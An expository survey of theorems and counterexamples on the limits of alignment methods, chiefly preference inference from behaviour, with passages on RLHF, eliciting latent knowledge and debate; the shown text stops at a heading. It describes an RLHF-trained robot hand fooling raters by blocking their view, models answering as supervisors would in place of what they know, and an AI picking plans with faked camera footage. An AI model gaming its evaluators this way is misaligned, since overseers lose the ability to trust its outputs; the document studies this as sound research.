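# Impossibility and identifiability results as evidence that an alignment method has a fundamental limit

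## What it means for an alignment method to have a fundamental limit

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Most of its methods are procedures for training a model or checking its work, and they all fail some of the time. The usual response is to improve the model or the training. A limit result is a theorem, lower bound or counterexample that someone offers as evidence that such improvements will not make the method reliable, however capable the model becomes. Similar results appeared earlier in logic, statistics and economics. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, listed more than forty impossibility results that they thought relevant to AI, including Turing's work on problems that no program can decide and Arrow's theorem on voting.

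### Three explanations for one failure

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) recounts a small failure that illustrates the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers used RLHF to train a robot hand to grasp an object in a three-dimensional environment, but the raters saw only flat images of it. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object, which looked the same in the images as reaching for it.

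The failed grasp has three possible explanations. The model may be too weak, in which case a larger network or longer training would produce a proper grasp. The model may have the ability, but the training fails to bring it out. Better elicitation (training, prompting or tooling that gets a model to use an ability it already has) would fix this. Or the method may have a limit that no model and no amount of further data of the same kind would remove. A single failed test is consistent with all three, so separating them requires experiments designed for that purpose.

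The hand example does show a fundamental limit, and no experiment is needed to see why. A hand grasping the object and a hand in front of it can produce the same flat image. Raters who see the same image have no basis for rating the two differently, so even with a more capable model and a million more ratings, the ratings would provide no basis for favoring the real grasp.

A second camera would remove this limit, and the method would still be RLHF. Casper and colleagues therefore classify the problem as "tractable". They call a problem "fundamental" if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, though they acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. They count people's poor judgment of difficult work as a fundamental problem. In a study they cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. This is an observation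 about particular people and summaries, and no theorem supports it. Calling a limit "fundamental" therefore means little without specifying the method, including the data it uses, and the kind of support for the claim.

Limit results have mostly concerned three methods. Preference inference uses a record of a person's behavior to infer a reward function, which scores how much the person values each outcome. Eliciting latent knowledge, a problem Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), is to train a model to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts its supervisors cannot observe. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, in the hope that the judge can settle a series of small disputes when the whole question would be too hard.

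### Identifiability

The flat images of the hand illustrate a problem statisticians have long studied, and a smaller example makes it precise. If an instrument shows only the sum of two unknown numbers, a and b, and it reads 10, the pairs (3, 7) and (6, 4) would both produce that reading.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, and it is the factor by which the data should shift the odds between them. Here both pairs predict a reading of 10 with certainty, so the ratio is 1. Each further reading also multiplies the odds by 1, so after ten million readings, someone who began by thinking (3, 7) twice as likely as (6, 4) should still think so. A faster computer or a better statistician would not change this. A single reading of a alone would distinguish the pairs, because if a is 3, then b is 7.

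A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely, which means that different values of the quantity must always produce different patterns of data. In the example, the sum is identifiable but the pair is not. The pair is partially identifiable because the readings rule out most pairs, leaving nine if a and b are positive whole numbers. Whether the remaining ambiguity is a problem depends on what the answer is for. It matters to someone who has to bet on the value of a, but not to someone who needs only the sum.

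An added assumption can determine a and b when readings of their sum cannot. If we suppose that b exceeds a by 4, the readings yield only (3, 7). But that answer depends on the assumption, which no reading of the sum could show to be false. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found the same problem in preference inference. Even perfect knowledge of how a person behaves does not determine how much of the behaviour comes from what the person wants and how much from the person's mistakes.

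Having too little data is a different problem, because more data can solve it. Suppose the instrument has a typical error of 2. Three readings will not distinguish a sum of 10 from a sum of 11, but the average of a thousand readings has a typical error of about 0.06 and easily will. Brcic and Yampolskiy make this distinction in their survey. Where several causes produce the same data, they write, "No amount of data can enable identification".

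### Limits of information and limits of computation

The available information can also fully determine an answer that takes too much work to find. Suppose an argument has N steps, exactly one of which is false, and a judge can test any step but learns nothing about the others by doing so. Testing every step is sure to find the flaw, but testing in random order takes about N/2 checks on average. For an argument of a million steps, that is 500,000 checks, and a judge who can make only 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw.

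This is a limit of computation, whereas the sum of a and b gave a limit of information, and the two have different remedies. More readings of the sum don't help, but a different instrument settles the question. The million steps require no new data, and a larger computing budget helps in proportion. Any clue about where to look also helps, so a more capable checker may do far better than N/2. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest human debaters could often build arguments in which both sides knew something was wrong but neither could say where.

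RSA-2048 is a very large number from cryptography that a quick test proves is not prime. Its prime factors are fully determined, but nobody has a practical way to find them. Nobody has proved that the search must be slow either, and a large enough quantum computer would make it fast. A computational limit therefore always depends on assumptions, stated or not, about the machine doing the computation.

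*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) examines one dilemma in both forms. An AI tries to advise a defender without helping an attacker, but the attacker hears everything the defender hears. In the information model, a treasure lies in one of two places and each player picks one to search. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0; otherwise each gets 1/2. Without advice, each expects 1/2. If the AI could tell only the defender where the treasure is, the defender would expect 3/4, but if it has to announce the location, both are back at 1/2. Faster computers would not help either player, because computation cannot reveal the location. In the computational model, the players know everything about their game but lack the computing power to solve it. Advice that gives the defender her best strategy then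 also lets the attacker compute his. Here a faster computer would matter a great deal, because an attacker who could solve the game unaided would not need the advice.

### Theorems, lower bounds and counterexamples

Mattsson and colleagues begin with an example in which the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy, then described such tactics to a user who claimed to expect them from a coworker. They point out that this example cannot show whether a tradeoff between helping victims and helping bullies is unavoidable, because some other reply might help only the victim.

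For a broad class of two-player games, and an attacker with at least the defender's computing power plus a certain minimum, it has been proved that three things cannot all hold: the advice is public, it lets the defender find her best strategy in every game, and the attacker still cannot find his in at least one game. A theorem of this kind is the strongest support a limit can have, because the conclusion must hold wherever the premises do. But the AI can avoid the conflict by giving up one of the three conditions. It can advise the defender in private, accept that its advice helps the attacker, or stay silent. The result also matters only if the attacker cannot solve all the games without help, which requires a separation between two classes of computational problem that experts believe in but have not proved.

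Proofs differ in what they assume. Brcic and Yampolskiy marked each entry in their table as proven, unproven or not rigorous, and added remarks. They count Armstrong and Mindermann's result as proven. They also count the claim that humans cannot control a superior AI as proven, but with the qualification "under degenerate conditions". They list Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops working once people aim at it, as not proven.

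A lower bound is also a theorem, but it concerns how much work a task requires, and it covers only procedures of a stated kind. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the question are correct and support it. A debater asserts that 50 do. One bad paper among the 50 would reverse the verdict, so an opponent must check them all. The paper proves a general version for debates that have only black-box access to human judgement, meaning that the participants can ask for a verdict but cannot inspect how the person reaches it. It states that the proof needs this assumption and concludes that further progress on debate requires relaxing it. Most lower bounds seem best read this way, as ruling out a family of procedures and identifying the assumption that defines it.

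A counterexample without an accompanying proof is the weakest kind of evidence about a whole class of methods. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, described the problem as "unsolved in the worst case". For every training strategy its researchers had thought of, they could describe a case in which the model would give plainly wrong answers despite having the latent knowledge to answer correctly, for instance because it had learned to answer as its human supervisors would. Each such case, if it is coherent, shows that the strategy does not always work, but it proves nothing about the next strategy. The centre offered $5,000 for any proposal that would force it to invent a new counterexample, and Christiano and colleagues had written that they saw little reason yet to think the obstacle insurmountable. A long run of defeated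 proposals is still some evidence, much as a long run of failed attempts at a proof is.

### "Some case" and "most cases"

A counterexample shows that an alignment method fails in at least one possible situation. Limit results of this kind are easy to misread as showing that the method fails in most situations. The people who build counterexamples know the difference. For one of theirs, Christiano and colleagues assume that the model reasons in a particular, simplified way, and hold that a training strategy must not fail there "regardless of how likely that is". The Alignment Research Center added that situations like those in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice".

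"For every strategy there is a case that defeats it" is a weaker claim than "there is one case that defeats every strategy". The first doesn't imply the second, just as every lock on a street having a key doesn't mean that one key opens them all. Christiano and colleagues say their work could end with something close to the stronger claim, a single test case that defeats all the algorithms they can think of.

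A valid impossibility proof may show only that a method fails in some cases. In the earlier example of two numbers that sum to 10, whatever pair an estimator gives, there is a possible world in which that answer is wrong. This proves that no estimator is right in every world. Yet if the truth is (3, 7) in 99 worlds out of 100, an estimator that always answers (3, 7) is right 99 per cent of the time.

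### Worst-case and average-case guarantees

That estimator has a good average-case guarantee, which holds on average over a stated distribution of inputs, but no worst-case guarantee, which would hold on every input. Li and colleagues contrast two debate protocols in these terms. An earlier protocol allows training to produce debaters who are honest on all but a small fraction of questions, while theirs makes honesty the best policy on every question. A method that is right on 99.9 per cent of a million questions is wrong on a thousand, which could all be on one subject, and that figure no longer applies if people start to ask different questions.

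Many limit results rule out only worst-case guarantees. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents a proof that checking whether a system is safe is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. It also calls the idea of a safety-critical AI system a logical impossibility. The proof does not support that conclusion, because a problem that is hard in its worst instances can still be easy in the ones engineers meet. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists several hardness results of this type but acknowledges that they do not show that every restricted system or every alignment property is hard to verify.

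The worst case still matters, because inputs do not always arrive at random. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond by searching through possible plans and choosing the ones whose predicted camera footage looks best to people. If one plan in a million swaps the diamond for a fake and leaves flawless footage, a random choice would pick it one time in a million. A search for flawless footage may well pick it first, and a better search is more likely to. They also consider the worst case because a method that works on systems of roughly human ability may break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another.

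## The no-free-lunch theorem for inferring preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning term for inferring preferences from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour, usually recordings of a person doing some task, and infers a reward function from it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted both a model of how people and animals learn and a source of reward functions for training machines.

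Copying a driver's behaviour is more direct than inferring the driver's preferences, but the copy repeats the driver's mistakes and has little guidance on unfamiliar roads. A system that acted on what the driver wanted could do better on both counts, but it would first have to distinguish the driver's mistakes from the driver's preferences. Early methods assumed that people make no mistakes, and later ones assumed that mistakes are random and rarer the worse they are. Real mistakes often follow a pattern. If a dieter gives in at every doughnut shop, a method that assumes random mistakes will infer that the dieter simply wants doughnuts.

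Armstrong and Mindermann proved in a 2018 NeurIPS paper that the pattern of mistakes and the reward function cannot be learned together from behaviour alone, which rules out an obvious remedy. They called the result a no-free-lunch theorem, after Wolpert and Macready's theorems that no optimisation method beats the others on average over all possible problems. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), a version of their paper under another title, contains the proofs.

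### Planners, rewards and policies

The setting is a simplified world with finitely many states and actions. Taking an action in a state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A policy π lists the action that the person takes in each state. The planner p maps every possible reward function to a policy. It contains everything about how the person turns wants into actions, including skill, habit, forgetfulness and bias. Because it covers every reward function, it also describes how the same person would behave if she wanted something else.

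A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy if p(R) = π. The observer has to find the right compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows π completely, even in states the person has never been in. The observer can then predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing more by watching.

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. It rules out only the planners that could not produce π for any reward function.

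### An agent that always turns left

Suppose a driver passes ten junctions and turns left at each one. At least three quite different pairs fit.

In the first, the driver is perfectly rational and likes turning left. Each left turn is worth 1 and each right turn 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. The same construction works for any behaviour. If everything a person does gets a reward of 1 and everything she might have done instead gets 0, she comes out as perfectly rational. Under this construction, a person who dropped a glass would be interpreted as having wanted to drop it.

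The second driver is anti-rational. Each left turn is worth −1 and each right turn 0, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward, which is again left. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R) because the two minus signs cancel. Every compatible pair, including the true one, therefore has an opposite that is also compatible.

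The third driver is indifferent. Every action is worth 0, and the planner returns "turn left" for any reward function, so the behaviour is hard-coded and doesn't serve any goal the driver has.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. All three predict every left turn with certainty, so another thousand left turns would not change the odds between them. This ambiguity becomes a problem when an assistant takes over the driving and tries to give the driver what she wants. The assistant's regret is the greatest total reward it could have earned her minus the total it earned, both scored by her true reward function. The figures for ten junctions are as follows.

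| True explanation | True reward for left / right | Regret if the assistant always turns left | Regret if it always turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational driver | 1 / 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Anti-rational driver | −1 / 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Indifferent driver | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that believes the driver is rational turns left, and she loses 10 if she is actually anti-rational. If it believes she is anti-rational, it turns right, and she loses 10 if she is actually rational. If it believes she is indifferent, it has no reason to choose either direction, and she may also lose 10.

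The table leaves out worse cases. A hard-coded planner is compatible with any reward function, including one that gives −1 for left and +1 for right. Under that reward function, the driver hates turning left but does it from a habit she cannot break. Ten more left turns give her a total reward of −10, while ten right turns would give +10. Her regret is therefore 20, the largest possible over ten turns with rewards between −1 and 1.

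*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why rival theories that make identical predictions are a bigger problem for preferences than for science. Suppose a theory says that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could rule it out in favour of general relativity, but anyone who used it would make the same correct predictions, so the choice between the two theories has no practical effect. Two accounts of a person's preferences, however, can agree on everything she will do and still call for opposite kinds of help. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. Her behaviour fits an account in which she would rather drink less coffee and is making a mistake by drinking it, but also one in which she would love heroin if she tried it and is making a mistake by not trying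 it.

### How large the regret can get

The second theorem puts a lower bound on regret. Define a policy's worst-case regret as its regret under whichever reward function is worst for it. In any environment, for any policy π,

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. A policy that earns a total reward of V under R earns −V under −R, so these terms cancel when we add the policy's regrets under the two functions. The sum of the regrets is therefore the best achievable total under R plus the best achievable total under −R, which is the same for every policy. This sum is also the regret of the worst policy under R, because that policy is the best one under −R. If we choose the R that makes the sum as large as possible, the sum equals the largest regret that any policy can have. Every policy therefore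 has at least half of this maximum regret under at least one of R and −R.

At the ten junctions the largest possible regret is 20, so no policy can guarantee a regret below 10. An assistant that always turns left could have a regret of 20. One that tosses a coin at each junction has an expected regret of at most 10, which matches the bound. Armstrong and Mindermann's policies are deterministic, but the argument also works for random ones. Tossing a coin therefore gives the best guarantee available here, although it uses no information about the driver.

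Combining the two theorems gives the no-free-lunch result. The first theorem shows that every reward function is compatible with the driver's behaviour, so considering only the compatible ones does not lower the bound.

Like many of the results in the previous section, this one is about the worst case. An observer with good reason to think R more probable than −R can do well on average, but if the observer considers them equally probable, every policy has an average reward of zero. How well the observer can do therefore depends heavily on where the probabilities come from.

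### More environments

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour leaves her reward function ambiguous. Adding the same constant to all of a driver's rewards, or doubling them, does not change what she should do, so this ambiguity is harmless for an assistant in the same environment. The ambiguity is more serious if she turns left at a junction with a bakery on the left and a steep hill on the right, because she may want the bakery or dislike the hill. Observing her in a second town, where the bakery is at the top of the hill, could show which. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that observing behaviour in environments with sufficiently different dynamics guarantees that what is learned carries over to new environments, even if the observations do not completely determine the reward function.

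This works because the planner is known. We assumed that the driver goes after what she wants in both towns. If we drop that assumption and see her drive to the bakery in town after town, wherever it is, she may love the bakery and choose well, or loathe it and choose as badly as possible. Both explanations fit because the minus signs cancel in every town. The indifferent planner also fits, because it can return whatever she did in each town. The extra towns eliminate some pairs, such as a rational driver who only likes turning left, but they never show whether she loves or loathes the bakery.

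### Why simpler explanations are not truer ones here

The more original half of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper explains why a preference for simple explanations, often called Occam's razor, doesn't rule out a driver who picks the worst option at every junction, even though that explanation seems contrived. Such a preference is usually enough to get around a no-free-lunch theorem, because most of these theorems treat all possible worlds alike and simplicity gives a reason to favour some over others.

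They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a given programming language. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while a million coin tosses almost always have high complexity because the program has to contain the whole list. The complexity of a pair (p, R) is the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function.

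In any compatible pair, including the true one, running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent driver, the planner returns the policy whatever its input, and the reward function is always zero. For the rational driver, the reward function returns 1 when an action matches the policy and 0 when it doesn't, and the planner loops through the actions and picks the one with the highest reward. Negating both the planner and the reward function gives the anti-rational driver. This extra code doesn't get longer when the person is more complicated.

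Now suppose that in some language these conversions never add more than c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a language c-reasonable, and for it they prove two bounds:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c

The first holds for all three degenerate pairs. The second means that a person's true reward function and its exact opposite, each with its matching planner, are about equally simple.

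These bounds alone do not show that a preference for simplicity leads to a wrong answer. The true pair must also be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but have not proved. Suppose that c is 200 and the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000,000 bits, so the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,200. A common way of favouring simplicity is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 200 bits changes the probability by a factor of 2 to the power 200. If the true pair is the simplest, this rule could still identify it with near certainty. But if the true pair takes 1,010,000 bits, the rule favours each degenerate pair over it by a factor of at least 2 to the power 9,800.

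They have three arguments for it. The first is that a reasonable account of a person has to contain her biases in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect known as anchoring. An account of a particular person would have to fix how strong the effect is for her, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain almost nothing of the kind. The rational and indifferent drivers have no regret by their own standards, and the anti-rational driver has a regret of 1 at every step. (A footnote in the paper gives this as −1, but the paper's own definition makes regret positive.)

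The second argument is that people disagree about what is rational, so any judgement about rationality adds information that isn't in the behaviour. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and some participants in a study of gambles changed their minds about the rational choice after hearing an argument. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses this as an inequality, H(R, p) > H(π), which means that there is more uncertainty, measured in bits, about the reward R and planner p together than about the policy π. An observer who knows that the driver always turns left, and considers the three degenerate pairs equally likely, still has about 1.6 bits of uncertainty about which pair is correct.

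The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long studied rationality without finding a simple procedure that extracts preferences from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this indicative but not a proof.

None of the three arguments quite proves the conjecture. Human behaviour is extremely complex, so the true pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce it. If a brain worked by applying a planner to a reward function, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain exactly that planner and reward function. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain the same program. The extra uncertainty in the second argument doesn't exclude this, since uncertainty about which pair is true is different from the length of the true pair's program. The search for a simple procedure is also weaker evidence than it looks,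 because nobody has had a complete record of anyone's behaviour to try one on. Brains may well be messier than a planner applied to a reward, which would favour the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

The second bound does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the true pair were the simplest, its opposite would be at most c bits longer. Two minus signs might add six bits, and a rule that halves the probability for each extra bit would then make the shorter version 64 times as probable. But which version is shorter depends on whether the language happens to record gains or losses, not on anything about the person.

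### Normative assumptions

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They also see the theorem as an instance of David Hume's argument that no description of what is the case settles what ought to be. They propose finding the smallest set of normative assumptions that would make it possible to learn the rest from data.

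In the driver example, assuming that people do not always choose the worst option rules out the anti-rational pair. Ruling out the indifferent pair requires a further assumption, such as that people usually have some reason for what they do. Observing more left turns could not confirm either assumption.

Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision as well as what she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding of Bob's would beat, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his manner, that he will probably win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could see that her decision procedure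 estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were above one half, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

That conclusion depends on the labels in the procedure. We have to know that the variable named "probability of winning" represents her probability of winning, and a brain has no labels. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, gives an example in which even the complete procedure doesn't determine what the agent wants. An agent keeps pressing one button, but changes to another whenever an outsider presses a separate switch. With the same procedure, the switch could be forcing the agent to act against its wishes, freeing it to do what it wanted all along, or changing what it wants.

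How many normative assumptions are needed is an open question. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes a hopeful possibility and a bleak one. In the hopeful one, programmers label a few examples, such as a case of anchoring that they mark as a bias, and the system generalises well enough to use psychology papers and novels as evidence about what people want. Without the labels, it could treat that writing as more behaviour to predict. In the bleak one, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Anchoring, he argues, is formally very close to a matter of taste. The system would then make mistakes in cases the labels didn't cover, and a more intelligent system would do no better, because the labels would not specify which distinction to draw.

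### Objections

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. In a language with built-in terms for human wants and biases, the true pair might be very short, which would defeat the conjecture for that language. But whoever designed the language would have had to decide what counts as a want and what counts as a bias, so the language would contain the normative assumptions. The second bound would also still hold, provided that minus signs added little to a program's length.

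Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also penalise slow programs, and find that their result still holds for the indifferent pair, and for the other two if the planner can read the reward function's source code. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent driver, whose reward function is zero, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the rational and anti-rational drivers. In practice, machine-learning systems favour simplicity through regularisation, which penalises complicated models, but few of these penalties closely resemble Kolmogorov complexity. Rohin Shah, introducing the republished version of Armstrong's post, wrote that the proof does not clearly extend to them, though he found it suggestive.

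One NeurIPS reviewer complained that the draft contained no experiments with people, and that existing methods perform well enough despite the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann could accept the second point, since they grant in the paper that these methods do well on many well-specified problems. The lack of experiments matters less for a theorem about what behaviour implies than for the question of how often the ambiguity causes harm, which they do not address.

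Another reviewer pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the no-free-lunch theorem in 2017, for an agent that sees a corrupted version of its true reward. The planner corresponds to the corruption. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also treats the two results as related. The objection affects who deserves credit for the theorem, not whether it holds, and the reviewer thought the argument about simplicity was both new and important. The reviewer also objected that the draft relied on a constant, c, with no upper limit and on a strong assumption about the complexity of human judgement. The authors' reply about the assumption persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score. In the later version, the claim about human judgement is a conjecture, but c still has no numerical value, and a language counts as reasonable if its c seems intuitively low enough.

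The most important practical objection is that human planners are not arbitrary. Nobody believes that people are anti-rational, so a theorem that allows for anti-rational planners may have little bearing on real people. Restricting the planners does help. In 2015, Evans and colleagues inferred preferences among restaurants fairly well by considering only six planners, some of which gave in to temptation or did not know which restaurants were open. Even then, some results took the form "either the agent's choices are very noisy or it fails to foresee temptation". How much one can learn also depends on the restriction. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if we assume only that a learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, its behaviour reveals its favourite action in each state but, in general, nothing more about its preferences. Stronger assumptions about the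 learner make it possible to estimate the whole reward function with a bounded error.

A commenter on Armstrong's post supported the objection with an example. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was enough to rule out the reward functions under which he wanted to be stabbed. He argued that a few such tests would remove most of the harmful candidates. Armstrong agreed that obvious constraints exclude the examples in his post. But he replied that a vast number of other wrong reward functions are simpler than the right one, and that adding constraints until only the right one is left amounts to writing it by hand.

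Another commenter showed how a plausible constraint can go wrong, using the assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want. If human activity is making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, for reasons nobody yet understands, a system built on this assumption could conclude that people want that future. The commenter still thought that simple constraints might be good enough, but Armstrong wanted to see them written out before he would have any confidence in them.

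## How much of a reward function behaviour can reveal once assumptions are added

If an observer assumes a particular planner, such as one that always picks the best action, the no-free-lunch theorem no longer applies and only the reward function is unknown, but behaviour still does not determine it. Russell had pointed this out by 1998, and in 2000 he and Ng described the class of reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

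Most methods assume that the agent plans in one of three ways. An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest total future reward. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward that follows the action if every later choice is optimal. A larger β means fewer mistakes. A maximal causal entropy agent maximises its total reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. All three discount future rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay.

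### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Adding the same constant to every reward is the simplest case of a larger family of changes called potential shaping. Choose a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number. If action a leads from state s to state s′, the shaped reward for that step is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gets a bonus for entering each state and loses it on leaving, and the two amounts are equal after discounting. Over a whole trajectory, these terms all cancel except the potential of the starting state, which the agent's later choices can't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping therefore preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same γ.

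Suppose a driver is either at home or at a bakery. From either place, the left road leads to the bakery and the right road leads home. She gets a reward of 1 for each step she begins at the bakery, and her γ is 0.5. Let Φ be 2 for the bakery and 0 for home.

| Place | Road | Leads to | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Left | Bakery | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Home | Right | Home | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
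| Bakery | Left | Bakery | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |
| Bakery | Right | Home | 1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |

With the original rewards she enjoys being at the bakery. With the shaped rewards she enjoys the trip there, feels nothing once there, and dislikes leaving. Either way she takes the left road every time. Her total reward starting from home is 1 in both cases (0 + ½ + ¼ + … and 1 + 0 + 0 + …).

Random mistakes do not help distinguish the two reward functions, because under either one the left road is better by 0.5 in total at both places. They do reveal the scale of her rewards. If β is 2, a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the left road 73 per cent of the time, and if all her rewards were twice as large she would take it 88 per cent of the time. A flawless driver would take it every time in both cases. Systematic mistakes can be informative too. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which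 a rational agent avoids a hole whatever the rewards beyond it, while an over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, showing the observer which one that is. But to draw these conclusions, the observer has to know β or know about the optimism.

### When the environment changes

Suppose the town swaps the roads, so that the left one leads back home and the right one leads to the bakery. An assistant with the original rewards would take the right road. An assistant that had learned the shaped rewards as rewards for taking particular roads would get 1 each time it took the left road from home, so it would keep taking that road and never reach the bakery. Under the driver's true rewards, it would get 0 when it could have got 1.

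The assistant would do better if it had learned the shaped rewards as rewards for moving from one place to another. Going from home to the bakery would still earn 1, so the assistant would switch to the right road. However, nobody has seen the left road lead from home back to home, so the driver's past behaviour fits any reward for that event, including a million. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proved a general version. Wherever an action's consequences differ between two environments, a reward function can fit the behaviour in the old environment perfectly and still assign any expected reward to that action in the new one. The proof requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads.

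### Several environments or discount rates

As in the earlier example of a second town, watching the driver after the swap would settle the matter. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out when a second environment is enough, for an agent that maximises its reward plus an entropy bonus with known weight λ. From one environment, the reward functions that fit a policy π are exactly those of the form

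f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the states that a may lead to)

for some function v, and any v will do. One number per state therefore remains unknown. In the town there are four rewards to find, and the driver's behaviour supplies two independent frequencies (how often she turns left at each place), which leaves two free numbers.

The unknown v is the value that the agent places on its future from each state. Behaviour in a single environment mixes this value with the immediate reward. Cao and colleagues proved that if two agents share a reward function but differ in their environments or discount rates, their behaviour usually separates value from immediate reward and determines the reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails if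 shaping the reward with different potentials in the two environments can produce the same result. Solving the equations for the town shows that only constant potentials do this, whether the roads swap or the second driver only has a different γ. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments.

The guarantee assumes perfect knowledge of both policies. If the two discount rates were 0.50 and 0.51, the guarantee would still hold, but small errors in the estimated frequencies would cause large errors in the inferred reward. Cao and colleagues warn that such sensitivity often matters in practice.

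An assumption can sometimes replace the second environment. In the town, one environment is enough if we assume that the reward depends only on where the driver is, because this rules out the shaped rewards, which also depend on the road. Her behaviour could contradict this assumption, which implies that she turns left equally often from home and from the bakery. But equal frequencies would not confirm it, because the shaped rewards would produce them too.

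### Which data determine which features of a reward

Skalse and colleagues compared the reward functions that are indistinguishable given a particular kind of data with those that would work equally well for a given use. Their results for unlimited data and an unchanged environment include the following.

| Data | What remains unknown | Enough to find a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal agent | Anything that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
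| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible events | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of short stretches | Scale, and in some environments everything except the order and sign of the rewards | Not always |

Comparisons made without error reveal less about a person's rewards than comparisons with some mistakes. Suppose someone always prefers the bakery to a café and the café to home. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit this, and so do 3, 1 and 0. She then has to choose between a road that always leads to the café and one that is equally likely to lead to the bakery or home. The second road is worth 1.5 on average under both sets of rewards, so she should take the café road if the café is worth 2, but not if it is worth 1. If she made more mistakes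 between closely matched options, the frequency of her mistakes would show how far apart the rewards are. This only works if her mistakes exactly follow the formula assumed to relate them to differences in reward, and the researchers acknowledge that people's mistakes rarely do.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

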